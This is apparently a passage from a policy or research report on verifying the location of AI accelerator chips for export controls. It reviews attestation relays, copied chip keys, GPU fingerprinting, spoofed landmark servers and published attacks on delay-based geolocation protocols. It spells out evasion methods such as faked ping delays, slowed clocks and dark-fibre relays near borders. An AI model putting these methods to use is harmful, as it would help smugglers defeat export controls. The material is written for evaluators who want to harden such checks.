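The software must also tie the attestation to the connection being timed. In slides for an internet standards hackathon in March 2026, Sardar (2026) listed seven values that could link an attestation to a TLS connection, the standard encrypted internet link. The example implementations on the list, including one from Meta, were all vulnerable to relays. A location check that uses the same kind of connection could have the same weakness, though the slides were not about location.

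### The host processor speaks for the chip

Most AI chips are built for large amounts of arithmetic and cannot run a network protocol themselves. In the later IAPS proposal, the server's main processor (CPU) handles the exchange for the chip, so every check passes through the owner's machine.

Under the proposal, the CPU should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. It must not be able to copy the accelerator's credentials, which would let it act as a proxy, or use them remotely, which would let it act as a relay. Newer products that keep the CPU and accelerator close together offer some protection.

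After the connection is open, each landmark sends a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the quickest. The proposal doesn't specify whether the accelerator signs every ping. If the CPU answers them without the accelerator, the landmark measures only the distance to the CPU, and the accelerator could be on another continent, provided it can supply a signature when the connection opens. An evaluator needs to know which component calculates the timed reply, and should be able to confirm it by separating the accelerator from the host and seeing whether the RTT changes. The 5G design from Texas A&M avoids the problem because its replies bypass the host.

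The verifier cannot rely on what the host reports about the accelerator either. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that software with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the accelerator's internal counters. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI accelerator.)

Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains a real attestation report from a machine they control and presents it with an organisation's real certificates. The report and the certificates both pass inspection, and the verifier does not detect that they belong to different computers.

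*PRA-TLS* (2026) offers a way to catch such a mismatch. Two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key from its hardware. One program encrypts the verifier's random number with this key, and the other has to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

A similar link between a CPU and its accelerator would be useful, because a location check has to establish that the two belong together. But the link would show only that they share a machine. The landmark would still have to time the reply to locate the machine, and the method would fail if an attacker could extract the key that both programs derive.

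### False landmarks

If the chip does the timing, the owner can impersonate the landmark server. In Semiconductor Engineering, Scott Best of Rambus describes a chip that estimates its position by pinging Google's servers. Inside a private data centre, the owner can make local machines respond at those servers' internet addresses, so the chip appears to be only 5 milliseconds from Google. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 5-millisecond round trip would place the chip within 750 km of a server that may actually be on the other side of the world.

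Best's remedy is for the landmark to sign its reply and for a security processor on the chip to check the signature, perhaps every time the chip starts up. The reply also has to include a fresh random number from the chip, or the owner could record old replies and play them back. With both in place, a local impostor cannot produce a valid reply, and forwarding the ping to the real landmark does not shorten the round trip.

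Authentication depends on the landmark's key staying secret. An impostor with a stolen landmark key could pose as that landmark near any chip that accepts the key, whereas a stolen chip key lets a proxy impersonate only one chip. Each landmark should therefore have its own key, which the verifier can revoke.

The chip's clock is still a weak point, because if the owner can slow it down, every delay looks shorter. A chip in Shanghai needs at least 17.6 ms to exchange messages with Tokyo over ordinary fibre, but with its clock running at 40% of normal speed it would record 7.0 ms and pass the 7.2 ms limit. *simTPM* raises a related concern about smart cards, many of which let the card reader stop their clock to save power. An attacker could use this feature to distort the card's timekeeping.

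A landmark can measure the time even when the chip starts the exchange. The chip requests a signed timestamp, uses the reply to create a second request, and receives a second timestamp. The difference between the timestamps is the RTT, and anyone can check the signatures later. But a proxy near the landmark could make both requests and pass the results to the distant chip. To prevent this, the second request has to include something that only the chip can produce. The check depends on the chip's key whichever side measures the time.

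### How well chips protect their keys

Vendors and outside researchers differ on how well the chip's private key is protected. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the key "unextractable", though GeoComply sells location checks and so has an interest in the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security issue for this kind of check and finds it unclear how well Nvidia's H100 protects its key. Research from 2025 and 2026 found that people with physical access can extract attestation keys from some commercial secure hardware at low cost. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data on the chip, explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it is meant to resist.

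This does not show that smugglers can copy the key of every AI chip, but they do have the necessary physical access. They also have time, since nobody expects a chip to answer while it is in transit or storage. Because each chip has its own key, an attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip they want to hide. An evaluator should therefore estimate the cost of extracting each additional key, as well as test whether extraction is possible. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so even a fairly expensive extraction could be worth it.

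Retired chips are another source of identities. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that anyone able to extract the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory give them to another CPU or GPU. A vendor can limit this by cancelling the certificates of scrapped chips, but only if the owners report that they scrapped them.

One response is stronger hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator and a secure processor, which would destroy the chip if anyone tried to extract the key. It estimates one to two years for development and another year to produce the enclosures and retrofit existing chips.

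Another check is to ask for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security could pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or similar office. A proxy with a copied key would not help an owner who had to hand over the chip. Staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers, and Avellar and Grunewald regard cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger evidence than a serial number. If a smuggler had also moved the copied key into a replica, the inspector would need evidence beyond attestation.

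### Identifying a chip by its physical quirks

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by the small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model, rather than by a stored key. A program can measure the effects of these differences. A smuggler who copies a chip's key would still have to reproduce those effects.

Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it differs from chip to chip, and the recorded values form a fingerprint. The program also takes a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip, so an owner cannot record one answer and reuse it when the seed changes.

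Before selling a chip, the vendor would run the program with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the returned fingerprint with the stored ones. The verifier can use each seed only once and must keep unused seeds secret. In the experiment, Tee and Happel registered each chip with eight runs per seed. Using a new seed every day for five years would require about 1,800 seeds, which would take roughly 12 hours of running time per chip before sale.

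They ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They then compared each of the remaining runs with all the registered fingerprints for the same seed and picked the closest. With one run, the closest fingerprint came from the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%). Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.

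This result is promising for such a simple comparison, especially since the chips were all the same model. But the test matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 known chips, so every fingerprint got a match. A location check has to decide whether a reply came from one particular chip or from something else, such as an unregistered chip or a simulation. The verifier would therefore need to set a maximum difference between a new fingerprint and the one on record, and measure false acceptances and false rejections at that limit. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a great deal, so a strict limit would reject some genuine replies.

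### The fingerprint takes too long to time

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal needs only 200 ms to travel through straight fibre to the opposite side of the Earth and back. If the verifier allows too much time for the run, the chip could be farther away than the verifier calculates.

If an attacker makes the program 1% faster, the reply is ready 29 ms early. The chip could then be up to 2,900 km farther away with signals travelling at fibre speed, or up to 4,350 km at vacuum speed. A 7% speedup could hide a chip anywhere on Earth, even over fibre. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km at fibre speed, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 ms, or about one part in 2,900.

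Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might optimise the program or overclock the GPU (run it faster than its normal speed). They tried neither and report no figures for how much the run time varied. They developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internals, so there is little reason to think the program already runs as fast as it can.

Timing a quick signed exchange and requesting the fingerprint separately, without a tight time limit, would not protect against a copied key. A proxy with the key could handle the timed exchange while the real chip calculates the fingerprint in another country. The fingerprint would show that the owner still has access to the chip, but the timing would show where the proxy is. A slow attestation followed by a session key that can leave the hardware fails in the same way. To be useful against a copied key, the fingerprint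 has to be part of the timed reply, so it has to be much faster or far more predictable.

Alpay and Alpay faced the same difficulty in their work on rented cloud machines, which produced the B200 location measurement. Their fingerprint is a map of how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. They argue that it prevents relaying, because a compliant machine elsewhere could not reproduce the registered chip's map, but they did not test a relay. They also timed the network separately, by contacting an open port on the host, so another machine could have answered at that port while the GPU produced its map somewhere else. Their certificate records both measurements together, which prevents anyone from altering them afterwards but does not prove that they came from the same place.

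Alpay and Alpay's evidence for identity is also weaker than Tee and Happel's. They ran one consumer GPU, an RTX 5090, at full load for six hours, and its map barely changed. To see whether maps differ between chips, they compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier matched all 358 processing units to the correct GPU, but the two GPUs are different products. The RTX 5090 has 170 units and a smaller cache, while the RTX PRO 6000 has 188 units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show that their method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they cite earlier fingerprinting research for that claim. This limitation matters because a smuggler replacing a chip with a decoy would presumably choose the same model.

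Because the map stays so stable, it would also be easy to replay. The verifier would need a way to make sure the chip had taken a new measurement, such as the changing seeds that Tee and Happel use.

Neither study included an attacker. Nobody tried to speed up the fingerprint, predict it from other chips' results or simulate the chip, and nobody timed a fingerprint from a landmark across a real network. Tee and Happel also list scale and stability as open questions. Their 24 GPUs are a tiny sample next to the hundreds of thousands a vendor might register, and they have yet to show that a fingerprint survives ageing, temperature changes, a power cycle or shipping. A vendor would take the first fingerprint at the factory and request the next once the chip was overseas in a different server, so genuine chips would undergo several of these changes before their first check.

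## Experiments in which an attacker changes the delays

Researchers have been attacking delay-based location methods since at least 2010, using ordinary internet hosts rather than AI chips. They first tried to mislead methods that estimate a host's position. Later researchers built protocols that check a claimed location, and tested them on hosts that reported false locations. Few of those hosts also altered the delays, so the published error rates are a poor guide to how often a determined smuggler would succeed. The studies below all predate 2025.

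### Choosing where to appear

The attacker in *Dude, Where's That IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) could make its delays longer but not shorter. It calculated how much delay to add by assuming that traffic moves at the speed of light in fibre, although most traffic covers ground more slowly. According to *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017), this attacker could fake its location but could not control which country it appeared to be in. Gill's team also found that methods using both delay and the layout of the network were easier to fool than methods using delay alone, which helped make delay-based location look more secure.

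Abdou and colleagues suspected that an attacker could do much better. They implemented three methods of estimating a position and attacked each one:

- Constraint-based geolocation converts each delay into a maximum distance, using a line fitted to earlier measurements, and takes the middle of the area where the circles overlap. In the paper's example, the attacker tried to appear 15,092 km from its true location, and the estimate fell 71 km from the intended spot.
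- GeoPing compares the host's delays with those of reference machines at known places and picks the machine with the most similar pattern. The attacker tried to appear 8,055 km away and missed by 71 km.
- The segmented polynomial method fits separate curves to short and long delays. The attacker tried to appear 6,617 km away and missed by 75 km.

Abdou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and only some of their attackers faked a location within 100 km of the one they intended. Still, an attacker with an error of 71 km could choose which country to appear in almost anywhere in the world.

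The attackers improved on the 2010 result partly by modelling the speed of internet traffic more realistically, which alone almost doubled the accuracy of an attacker who could only add delay. Some attackers could also make delays look shorter, and the most accurate had less than a fifth of the 2010 approach's error.

### Making delays look shorter

The researchers shortened the measured delays without sending signals faster than light. They exploited the standard ping tools that landmarks often use to measure delay, which engineers wrote for diagnosing networks. Some of these tools put the sending time in the packet and calculate the delay from the copy that comes back, which the replying machine can change. Others store the sending time locally but send packets with predictable contents, so a machine can send its reply before the ping arrives. As a demonstration, Abdou and colleagues set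 up a stationary machine whose measured RTT fell by 2 ms with each ping for 25 pings in a row.

A landmark that keeps its own time and sends an unpredictable challenge prevents both tricks. A well-built check on an AI chip already works this way, but a vendor could easily build one that does not. The later IAPS proposal, for example, does not specify whether the chip signs each ping. If the pings are unsigned, the owner may be able to shorten the measured delay at will, which would make the distance bound worthless. An evaluator therefore has to attack the timing code, even if the protocol's design looks sound.

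### CPV: is the client inside the triangle?

*CPV*, an earlier paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, proposed a protocol meant to withstand delay padding. Client Presence Verification (CPV) checks a client's claimed location rather than trying to find its position. It picks three landmarks that form a triangle around the claimed location and tests whether the client is inside.

1. Each landmark in turn sends the client a signed timestamp, which the client has to forward to all three landmarks immediately.
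2. The landmarks now know how long a message takes to travel from one landmark to another through the client. For each pair of landmarks, they keep the faster direction, since congestion only adds delay. From the three remaining totals, they calculate the one-way delay between the client and each landmark.
3. They treat the delays as lengths and work out the areas of three small triangles, each of which joins the client to two landmarks. If the client is inside the large triangle, the small ones exactly fill it. If the client is outside, their combined area is larger.
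4. They repeat the measurement, up to 600 times in the experiments, and accept the claim if a large enough share of the rounds pass.

If the landmarks are A, B and C and the client is T, a round passes when

area(ABT) + area(BCT) + area(CAT) ≤ area(ABC) + *ε*

where *ε* is a tolerance for the irregularities of real networks. The protocol also rejects a round if the client seems farther from a landmark than the other landmarks are.

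A client can delay the messages it forwards, which can even shorten one of the calculated delays. In an example from the paper, raising one total from 9 to 13 this way reduces the calculated delay to one landmark from 3 to 1. But Abdou and colleagues prove that a client outside the triangle can appear inside only if at least one of the three totals shrinks, and delaying messages can only increase them.

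The proof assumes points on a flat map, with delay proportional to distance. On the real internet, a direct route often takes longer than a detour through a third machine, so the three delays cannot form a triangle. With the main method of estimating delays, this happened in about 500 of the typical client's 1,800 triangles. CPV counts such failures against the client, but it also needs the tolerance *ε*, which an attacker who adds delay might be able to exploit, though the experiments did not test this.

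In April 2013, Abdou and colleagues ran CPV on 80 computers in the United States and Canada from PlanetLab, a research network. They formed 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain, and for each one had every other computer claim to be at its centre. This gave 146 true claims and 2,301 false ones. Half of the false claims came from computers less than 700 km outside the triangle.

With 600 rounds per claim, CPV falsely accepted 7.3% of the false claims and falsely rejected 13% of the true ones. With only ten rounds, it falsely rejected 35% of the true claims. Most of the errors came from honest clients near the edge of a triangle. When the researchers excluded those whose distance from a side was less than a tenth of that side's length, false acceptances fell to 1.0% and false rejections to 2.0%.

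*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) gives the last two figures in its summary of the work, but they are probably too good. The published percentages fit a remaining group of either 49 or 98 honest clients, so 2.0% would be one or two machines. The researchers also used their knowledge of which clients were honest to choose the best tolerance and pass mark for each triangle, then scored CPV on the same clients. A verifier would have to set both values before seeing the chips it is checking.

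The false claimants in this experiment only lied about their location. They did not pad their replies or use a proxy, though a proxy is a much more obvious way to beat CPV than padding. A machine inside the triangle can forward the client's timestamps, and the landmarks will locate that machine instead. Abdou and van Oorschot suggest attaching a small computational puzzle to every timestamp, so that a proxy serving many clients falls behind and its replies arrive late. They support this with a queueing calculation but had not added the puzzles to their online demonstration. Puzzles might hurt a cheap commercial proxy service with thousands of customers, but a smuggler could buy more computers. For an AI chip, a signature from the chip's own key is a better defence, as long as nobody has copied the key.

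### VerLoc: hosts that check each other

CPV relies on trusted landmarks. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) is designed to work without them. It is meant for networks such as Nym, an anonymity service run by many separate operators, where the servers have to check each other's locations and some operators may be lying.

VerLoc assigns each server a random set of other servers as its references, at least 80 in the simulations. The assignment depends on a public random number, so an attacker cannot choose its own references. Each pair of servers exchanges 200 pings in each direction and publishes the quickest. Anyone can then use a server's published delays to calculate its best-fitting position and the country it is most likely to be in.

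VerLoc also gives each server a confidence score, which is the share of its references whose delays look plausible for the claimed locations. A delay is implausible if the signal would have had to travel faster than light in fibre, or much more slowly than traffic normally covers that distance. The second case catches most false claims, because a server that claims to be closer to a reference than it is cannot speed up its replies to match the claimed distance. VerLoc rejects any server with a score below 0.2.

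The attackers in Kohls and Diaz's simulation both lied about their location and altered their timing. The researchers placed 1,000 servers at random in 15 European countries and drew the delays between them from a model based on 1.8 million real measurements. Each attacker claimed to be in a country other than its own and knew all of VerLoc's settings. An attacker could only add delay if its reference was honest, but the two could invent perfect timings if the reference was also an attacker.

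A group of 50 attackers got between a third and half of their false locations accepted without the confidence score, and none with it. The table shows the results as the number of attackers grew. The last column comes from subtracting the paper's other counts from the number of honest servers.

| Attackers among 1,000 servers | False locations accepted | Honest servers rejected for a low score | Honest servers placed in the wrong country |
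|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 of 950 | 135 |
| 200 | 0 | 23 of 800 | 150 |
| 300 | 3 | 105 of 700 | 119 |
| 350 | 3 | 151 of 650 | 98 |

Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc withstands attackers who control up to about 20% of the network. That conclusion seems right for false acceptances, although they picked the 0.2 threshold because it perfectly separated honest servers from lying ones in the 50-attacker case.

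False rejections are a bigger problem than suggested by the paper's summary, which counts an honest server as falsely rejected only if its score is too low. In a border check, an honest chip that appears to be in the wrong country has also failed. Counting both kinds of failure, 14% of honest servers failed VerLoc's checks with 50 attackers and 22% with 200. Europe's small countries make this a hard test, and a check that only had to rule out China would do better.

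Far more servers scored low on the real internet than the simulation would have led a verifier to expect. When Kohls and Diaz applied the score to 943 European servers on the live Nym network, about a third fell below the 0.2 threshold, even though they had made the test for slow replies much more lenient. They did not expect any deliberate attacks. Some operators may have carelessly given wrong locations, so not every low score was necessarily a mistake.

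### BFT-PoLoc: how far away could the host be?

Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) also allow for dishonest landmarks in *BFT-PoLoc*, but their protocol produces a distance instead of a score. They all worked at Witness Chain, whose system runs on the Ethereum and Solana blockchains, so they were testing their own company's product.

The protocol uses every landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed location. Each landmark exchanges signed messages with the host and converts the shortest delay into a maximum distance. It does this with a curve fitted to servers at known locations, which follows the farthest server seen at each delay. For every direction from the claimed location, the protocol then calculates how far away the host could be without contradicting the landmarks. The greatest of these distances is the "uncertainty". If the verifier expects a certain share of landmarks to be dishonest,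 the protocol ignores that share of the smallest distances in each direction, because dishonest landmarks could have made them up.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the host's true location is no farther from the claimed one than the uncertainty, provided that the share of dishonest landmarks is below the assumed figure and the curves never underestimate a distance.

The researchers tested the protocol with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. They had 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba claim to be in the mainland United States, and compared them with 450 devices that really were there.

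| Landmarks | Greatest uncertainty allowed | False claims caught | Honest devices rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,000 km | all | 20% |
| 37 | 1,000 km | all | 15% |
| 450 | 1,000 km | all | 5% |
| 450 | 1,500 km | 90% | 2% |

The devices could not run the company's software, so they answered ordinary pings instead of signed messages, without manipulating the delays. The lack of padding matters less here than it did for CPV, because padding can only increase the uncertainty and make a false claim easier to catch. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the 1,000 km limit after seeing that every false claim exceeded it. Even if they had fixed the limit in advance, catching all 206 false claims would be compatible with an underlying false acceptance rate of about 1.5%.

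A limit of 1,000 km also lets a host be almost 1,000 km from where it claims to be. That may be acceptable in the middle of the United States, but it would not distinguish a host in Gdansk from one in Kaliningrad.

In a smaller test of commercial VPNs, five devices in Europe and three in South America reported that they were in the United States, first over a direct connection and then through VPN servers in Virginia and Texas. The lowest uncertainty was about 5,000 km without a VPN and rose to more than 9,000 km with one in the worst cases. This is what physics predicts for a proxy that only forwards traffic, but nobody tried a proxy that could sign the replies itself.

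### What a faster line would gain

None of the tests of CPV, VerLoc or BFT-PoLoc included an attacker with dark fibre or any other faster line. All three protocols would be vulnerable to such an attacker because they base their expected delays on ordinary internet traffic. The published measurements are enough to estimate roughly how much the attacker would gain.

Servers between about 400 and 1,500 km from one of BFT-PoLoc's landmarks had replied to it in 30 ms, so the landmark's curve converts 30 ms into at most about 1,500 km. A signal in perfectly straight fibre could travel 3,000 km and back in that time. A host with such a line could be twice as far away as the curve indicates, and the proof would no longer apply because the curve would have underestimated the distance.

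For CPV, suppose the landmarks are 1,000 km apart and traffic between them moves at four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, which Abdou and colleagues cite as a typical figure. Signals on a client's own straight fibre would travel 50% faster, so the client would seem a third closer to every landmark than it is. By adding delay to the paths that now seemed too short, it could pass the check from more than 400 km outside the triangle formed by the landmarks.

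VerLoc would lose its main way of catching liars, since a faster line hides the slow replies that give them away.

These are upper limits for ordinary glass fibre. Real cables bend, equipment adds delay, and the attacker would have to run a private line close to several landmarks whose locations the verifier could change. The attack would be much easier near a border, though. Straight fibre over the roughly 100 km between Gdansk and Kaliningrad adds only about 1 ms to the RTT, so a chip in Kaliningrad with a relay in Gdansk would look like a Gdansk chip on a slightly slow connection.

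A verifier can close this gap by assuming that signals always travel at full fibre speed, but it will then reject more honest devices. Sheng and colleagues measured this with 450 landmarks and a 1,000 km limit. Their fitted curves accepted about 95% of honest devices, the straight-line fit from constraint-based geolocation accepted about 85%, and full fibre speed accepted only 67%. Protecting against dark fibre in this way would therefore have raised false rejections from about 5% to 33%. A limit based on vacuum speed would have raised them further, so IAPS's guess of more than half seems less pessimistic.

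### When a landmark lies

CPV requires that the client control none of the landmarks. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a related protocol for web servers that also trusts its landmarks to report delays honestly. An attacker who takes over a landmark can report any delay, including a physically impossible one.

VerLoc gives each server dozens of randomly chosen references, so it tolerates a fairly large share of dishonest ones. BFT-PoLoc is more fragile in practice. Sheng and colleagues report that it can withstand 2% dishonest landmarks, or nine out of 450, with an error rate of 12%. They seem to have measured how much accuracy the protocol loses by ignoring some landmarks, without having those landmarks attack it.

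They recovered between two and six percentage points by ignoring a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop rejecting honest hosts, but it would help a smuggler, because the verifier would ignore the direction in which the host could be farthest from its claimed location. The forbidden country might be in that direction.

Dishonest landmarks can also spoil the calibration if the landmarks measure each other. In a simulation with 400 landmarks, 20% of them doubled their claimed distances without changing their delays, which made the fitted curves greatly overestimate distances. Sheng and colleagues largely fixed this by discarding the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay. But the filter can also discard honest landmarks with good connections. The curve may then underestimate distances, which is the dangerous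 error, so they suggest multiplying its distances by a correction factor (1.2 in their example).

### What carries over to a nearness test

A nearness test passes a chip only if it replies to a landmark within a fixed time. If the landmark sends unpredictable challenges and the chip signs its replies, the shifts of thousands of kilometres do not apply, because adding delay cannot help a chip pass. If the test relies on ordinary pings, Abdou and colleagues' method of shortening delays applies in full.

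The false acceptance rates for CPV and BFT-PoLoc measure how often a host passes when it lies about its location but otherwise behaves normally. A smuggler would look for a faster line, a relay close to the border or a copied key. Nobody tried any of these, so the rates do not apply to chip smuggling.

The 33% false rejection rate at fibre speed is more useful, because it comes from real hosts and a speed limit that signals in ordinary fibre cannot exceed. It probably overstates the problem for AI chips. Data centres usually have better connections than the average RIPE Atlas device, and BFT-PoLoc has to limit the host's position in every direction, whereas a nearness test can rule out a country with a single quick reply to a well-placed landmark.

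That same feature makes a nearness test more vulnerable to a dishonest landmark. If one quick reply is enough to pass, an attacker needs to corrupt only one landmark, so VerLoc's tolerance of 20% does not carry over. The verifier can still use BFT-PoLoc's idea of ignoring the most favourable measurements. It can require quick replies to two landmarks run by different organisations to tolerate one dishonest landmark, or to three to tolerate two. Each landmark must be close enough to rule out the forbidden country on its own. For the chip in Tokyo, this would mean a second landmark in or near the city.

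## Accuracy measured on the internet and where landmark servers must stand

An honest chip passes a nearness test only if its reply reaches the landmark before the cut-off, so the verifier needs to know how fast internet traffic travels in practice. Researchers have measured internet delays for more than two decades, mostly to work out where servers are. Their results show how close a landmark must be to a chip and roughly how many landmarks a worldwide scheme would need.

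### Why real replies take longer than physics requires

Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, explain why delay is a poor measure of distance. Cables follow practical routes instead of straight lines. Network operators choose paths for capacity more than for speed, and the detours can add thousands of kilometres. Routers also hold packets in queues, sometimes for a very long time.

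The later IAPS proposal warns that private backbones, the internal networks that link a company's own data centres, can add delay, and it recommends putting landmarks in data centres that connect directly to internet providers. It also warns that providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic through another country, which can make two machines in the same city seem far apart. A private backbone can also be more direct than the public internet, in which case a chip connected to it has the same advantage as one on dark fibre.

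Repeating the measurement and keeping the lowest reading removes most of the queueing delay, but not the delay added by detours, because every packet may take the same roundabout route. Delay is an especially unreliable measure of distance on long routes. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research finding that once a one-way journey takes more than 30 ms, distance probably accounts for less of the delay than other factors do.

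### Constraint-based geolocation

Constraint-based geolocation, one of the methods that Abdou and colleagues attacked, dates from 2004. It adds a calibration to the overlapping circles described earlier:

1. Each landmark times replies from the other landmarks, whose distances it knows, and plots delay against distance.
2. It draws a straight line below all the points and as close to them as possible. The line gives a top speed for ordinary traffic to that landmark, which can never exceed 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in fibre.
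3. It times the host that the verifier wants to locate, and uses the line to convert the delay into the radius of its circle.

In an example from Weinberg and colleagues, a host is within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. The circles around these places each cover parts of several countries, but the area they share is roughly Belgium.

The second step, calibration, makes the circles much smaller. For one real landmark, the line corresponded to 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre. A 10 ms round trip would then place the host within about 470 km, instead of 1,000 km.

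More elaborate methods also set a minimum distance for each delay, or fit curves instead of straight lines. When Weinberg and colleagues compared several methods on hosts around the world, the simpler ones worked better overall. A minimum distance fails when the network is congested, because a nearby host may reply slowly, and the team's data fitted this explanation for the result.

### The security cost of calibrating to typical traffic

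How much an attacker with a faster line can gain from calibration depends on the speed the verifier adopts.

The table shows what happens if a landmark in Tokyo, 1,080 km from the nearest Chinese territory, has to rule out China. Assuming a slower speed gives a longer time limit, which lets an attacker with perfectly straight fibre cover more distance.

| Assumed top speed | Where the figure comes from | Longest RTT that rules out China | How far away a chip on straight fibre could be |
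|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/ms | Light in a vacuum | 7.2 ms | 720 km |
| 200 km/ms | Light in fibre | 10.8 ms | 1,080 km |
| 153 km/ms | Fastest route between any two landmarks in Cho and colleagues' study | 14.1 ms | 1,410 km |
| 93.5 km/ms | One landmark's line in Weinberg and colleagues' study | 23.1 ms | 2,310 km |

If the check assumes a speed of 153 km per millisecond, a chip just inside China could pass with 3 ms to spare. At 93.5 km per millisecond, a chip in Shanghai, 1,760 km from Tokyo, could also pass. The 93.5 figure comes from a different landmark, so calibrating in Tokyo would give another speed, but any assumed speed below 200 km per millisecond could let a chip connected by dark fibre seem closer than it is.

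The later IAPS proposal would leave a gap even if the attacker had no dark fibre. It recommends a calibration curve with about 95% of the measured distances below it, so about one measurement in 20 would come from a landmark farther away than the curve allows. An attacker would need only a route as fast as the fastest 5% of ordinary ones, and might get one by choosing the right internet provider.

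Calibration also makes it risky to send repeated pings and keep the quickest reply, because each extra ping gives an attacker another chance of an unusually quick one. Keeping the quickest reply is safe if the time limit comes from the speed of light in a vacuum, because no number of attempts will produce a reply faster than light.

A calibrated limit also needs regular updates, unlike one based on the speed of light. Cho and colleagues compared the lowest RTTs between landmarks hour by hour over one day and found correlations of at least 99.5%, so a calibration should last a day. They cite other research showing that delays on long routes stay stable for hours or a few days, but no longer. Weinberg's team updated its calibration every day, using the previous two weeks of measurements.

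### Near and distant landmarks: the B200 and V100

Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented GPU machines show how much the choice of landmarks matters. In one test, a machine that its provider listed in Sofia, Bulgaria, pinged 48 public measurement points and got replies from 30. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which corresponds to a round trip of about 32 ms. If signals were assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would be about 4,750 km.

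Alpay and Alpay then checked whether the circles could rule out a list of decoy locations. The circles excluded nine, including New York, Mumbai and Sydney, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia. They report this as nine out of 11 decoys, but their list of 11 includes Sofia itself, so the correct count is nine out of ten. They dismissed Reykjavik because the machine's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian provider, but a smuggler could fake that evidence with a proxy.

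For the machine with the B200 chip, they had RIPE Atlas devices contact it instead. The nearest of the 168 usable devices got the 0.79 ms reply mentioned earlier, which gives a radius of 79 km at fibre speed or 118 km at vacuum speed. This time the circles excluded all 11 decoys.

The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because they used different kinds of message, sent in opposite directions, and the paper does not make clear whether the machine in Sofia was the one with the B200. Still, the difference between 3,168 km and 79 km is too large for the type of message to explain. It comes mainly from having a landmark with a short, direct route to the machine.

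A third test, on an older Nvidia V100, shows that the number of landmarks matters much less than the distance to the nearest one. Alpay and Alpay used 167 landmarks, almost as many as for the B200, but the closest reliable one was farther away. The tightest circle had a radius of 298 km, nearly four times the B200's, or about 447 km if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. That circle was still enough to exclude all 11 decoys.

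The landmarks placed the B200 "within 44 km" of its claimed data centre. That figure seems to be the distance between the estimated and claimed positions. It measures accuracy on a cooperative machine, but a verifier needs a limit on where the machine could have been. For the V100, the equivalent distance was 270 km.

Rejecting every decoy was also fairly easy, because nearly all the decoys on the published list are on other continents, and even a very loose check can distinguish Bulgaria from Australia. A circle of 447 km would easily exclude New York but might include several neighbouring countries, so a decoy just across the nearest forbidden border would have been a much harder test.

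No attacker took part in any of these measurements, and the timed replies came from the host machine, not the GPU.

### Catching servers that misstate their country

The largest test on hosts whose operators had a reason to lie about their location used commercial proxy servers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Weinberg was using VPN servers to see which websites different countries block. A server advertised as in Saudi Arabia did not show him the notice that people there get when they visit gambling sites, and it turned out to be in Germany.

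Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven services that together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One service advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City. The researchers timed each server against three landmarks per continent to identify its continent, then against 25 more landmarks on that continent.

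About a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country. Most of these were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Another third might or might not have been where the operators claimed. Databases that map IP addresses to locations usually listed the locations the operators claimed, so a verifier who relied on them would have missed much of the deception.

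This is good evidence that timing can expose false claims on the live internet, but the operators presumably had no reason to prepare for a timing test. They wanted to satisfy customers and streaming services, which check location by looking up IP addresses. Inconclusive measurements would also be a problem for a chip check. If a regulator had demanded proof of location from every host, hundreds of servers would have failed because the team could not classify them, though some may have been in the right country.

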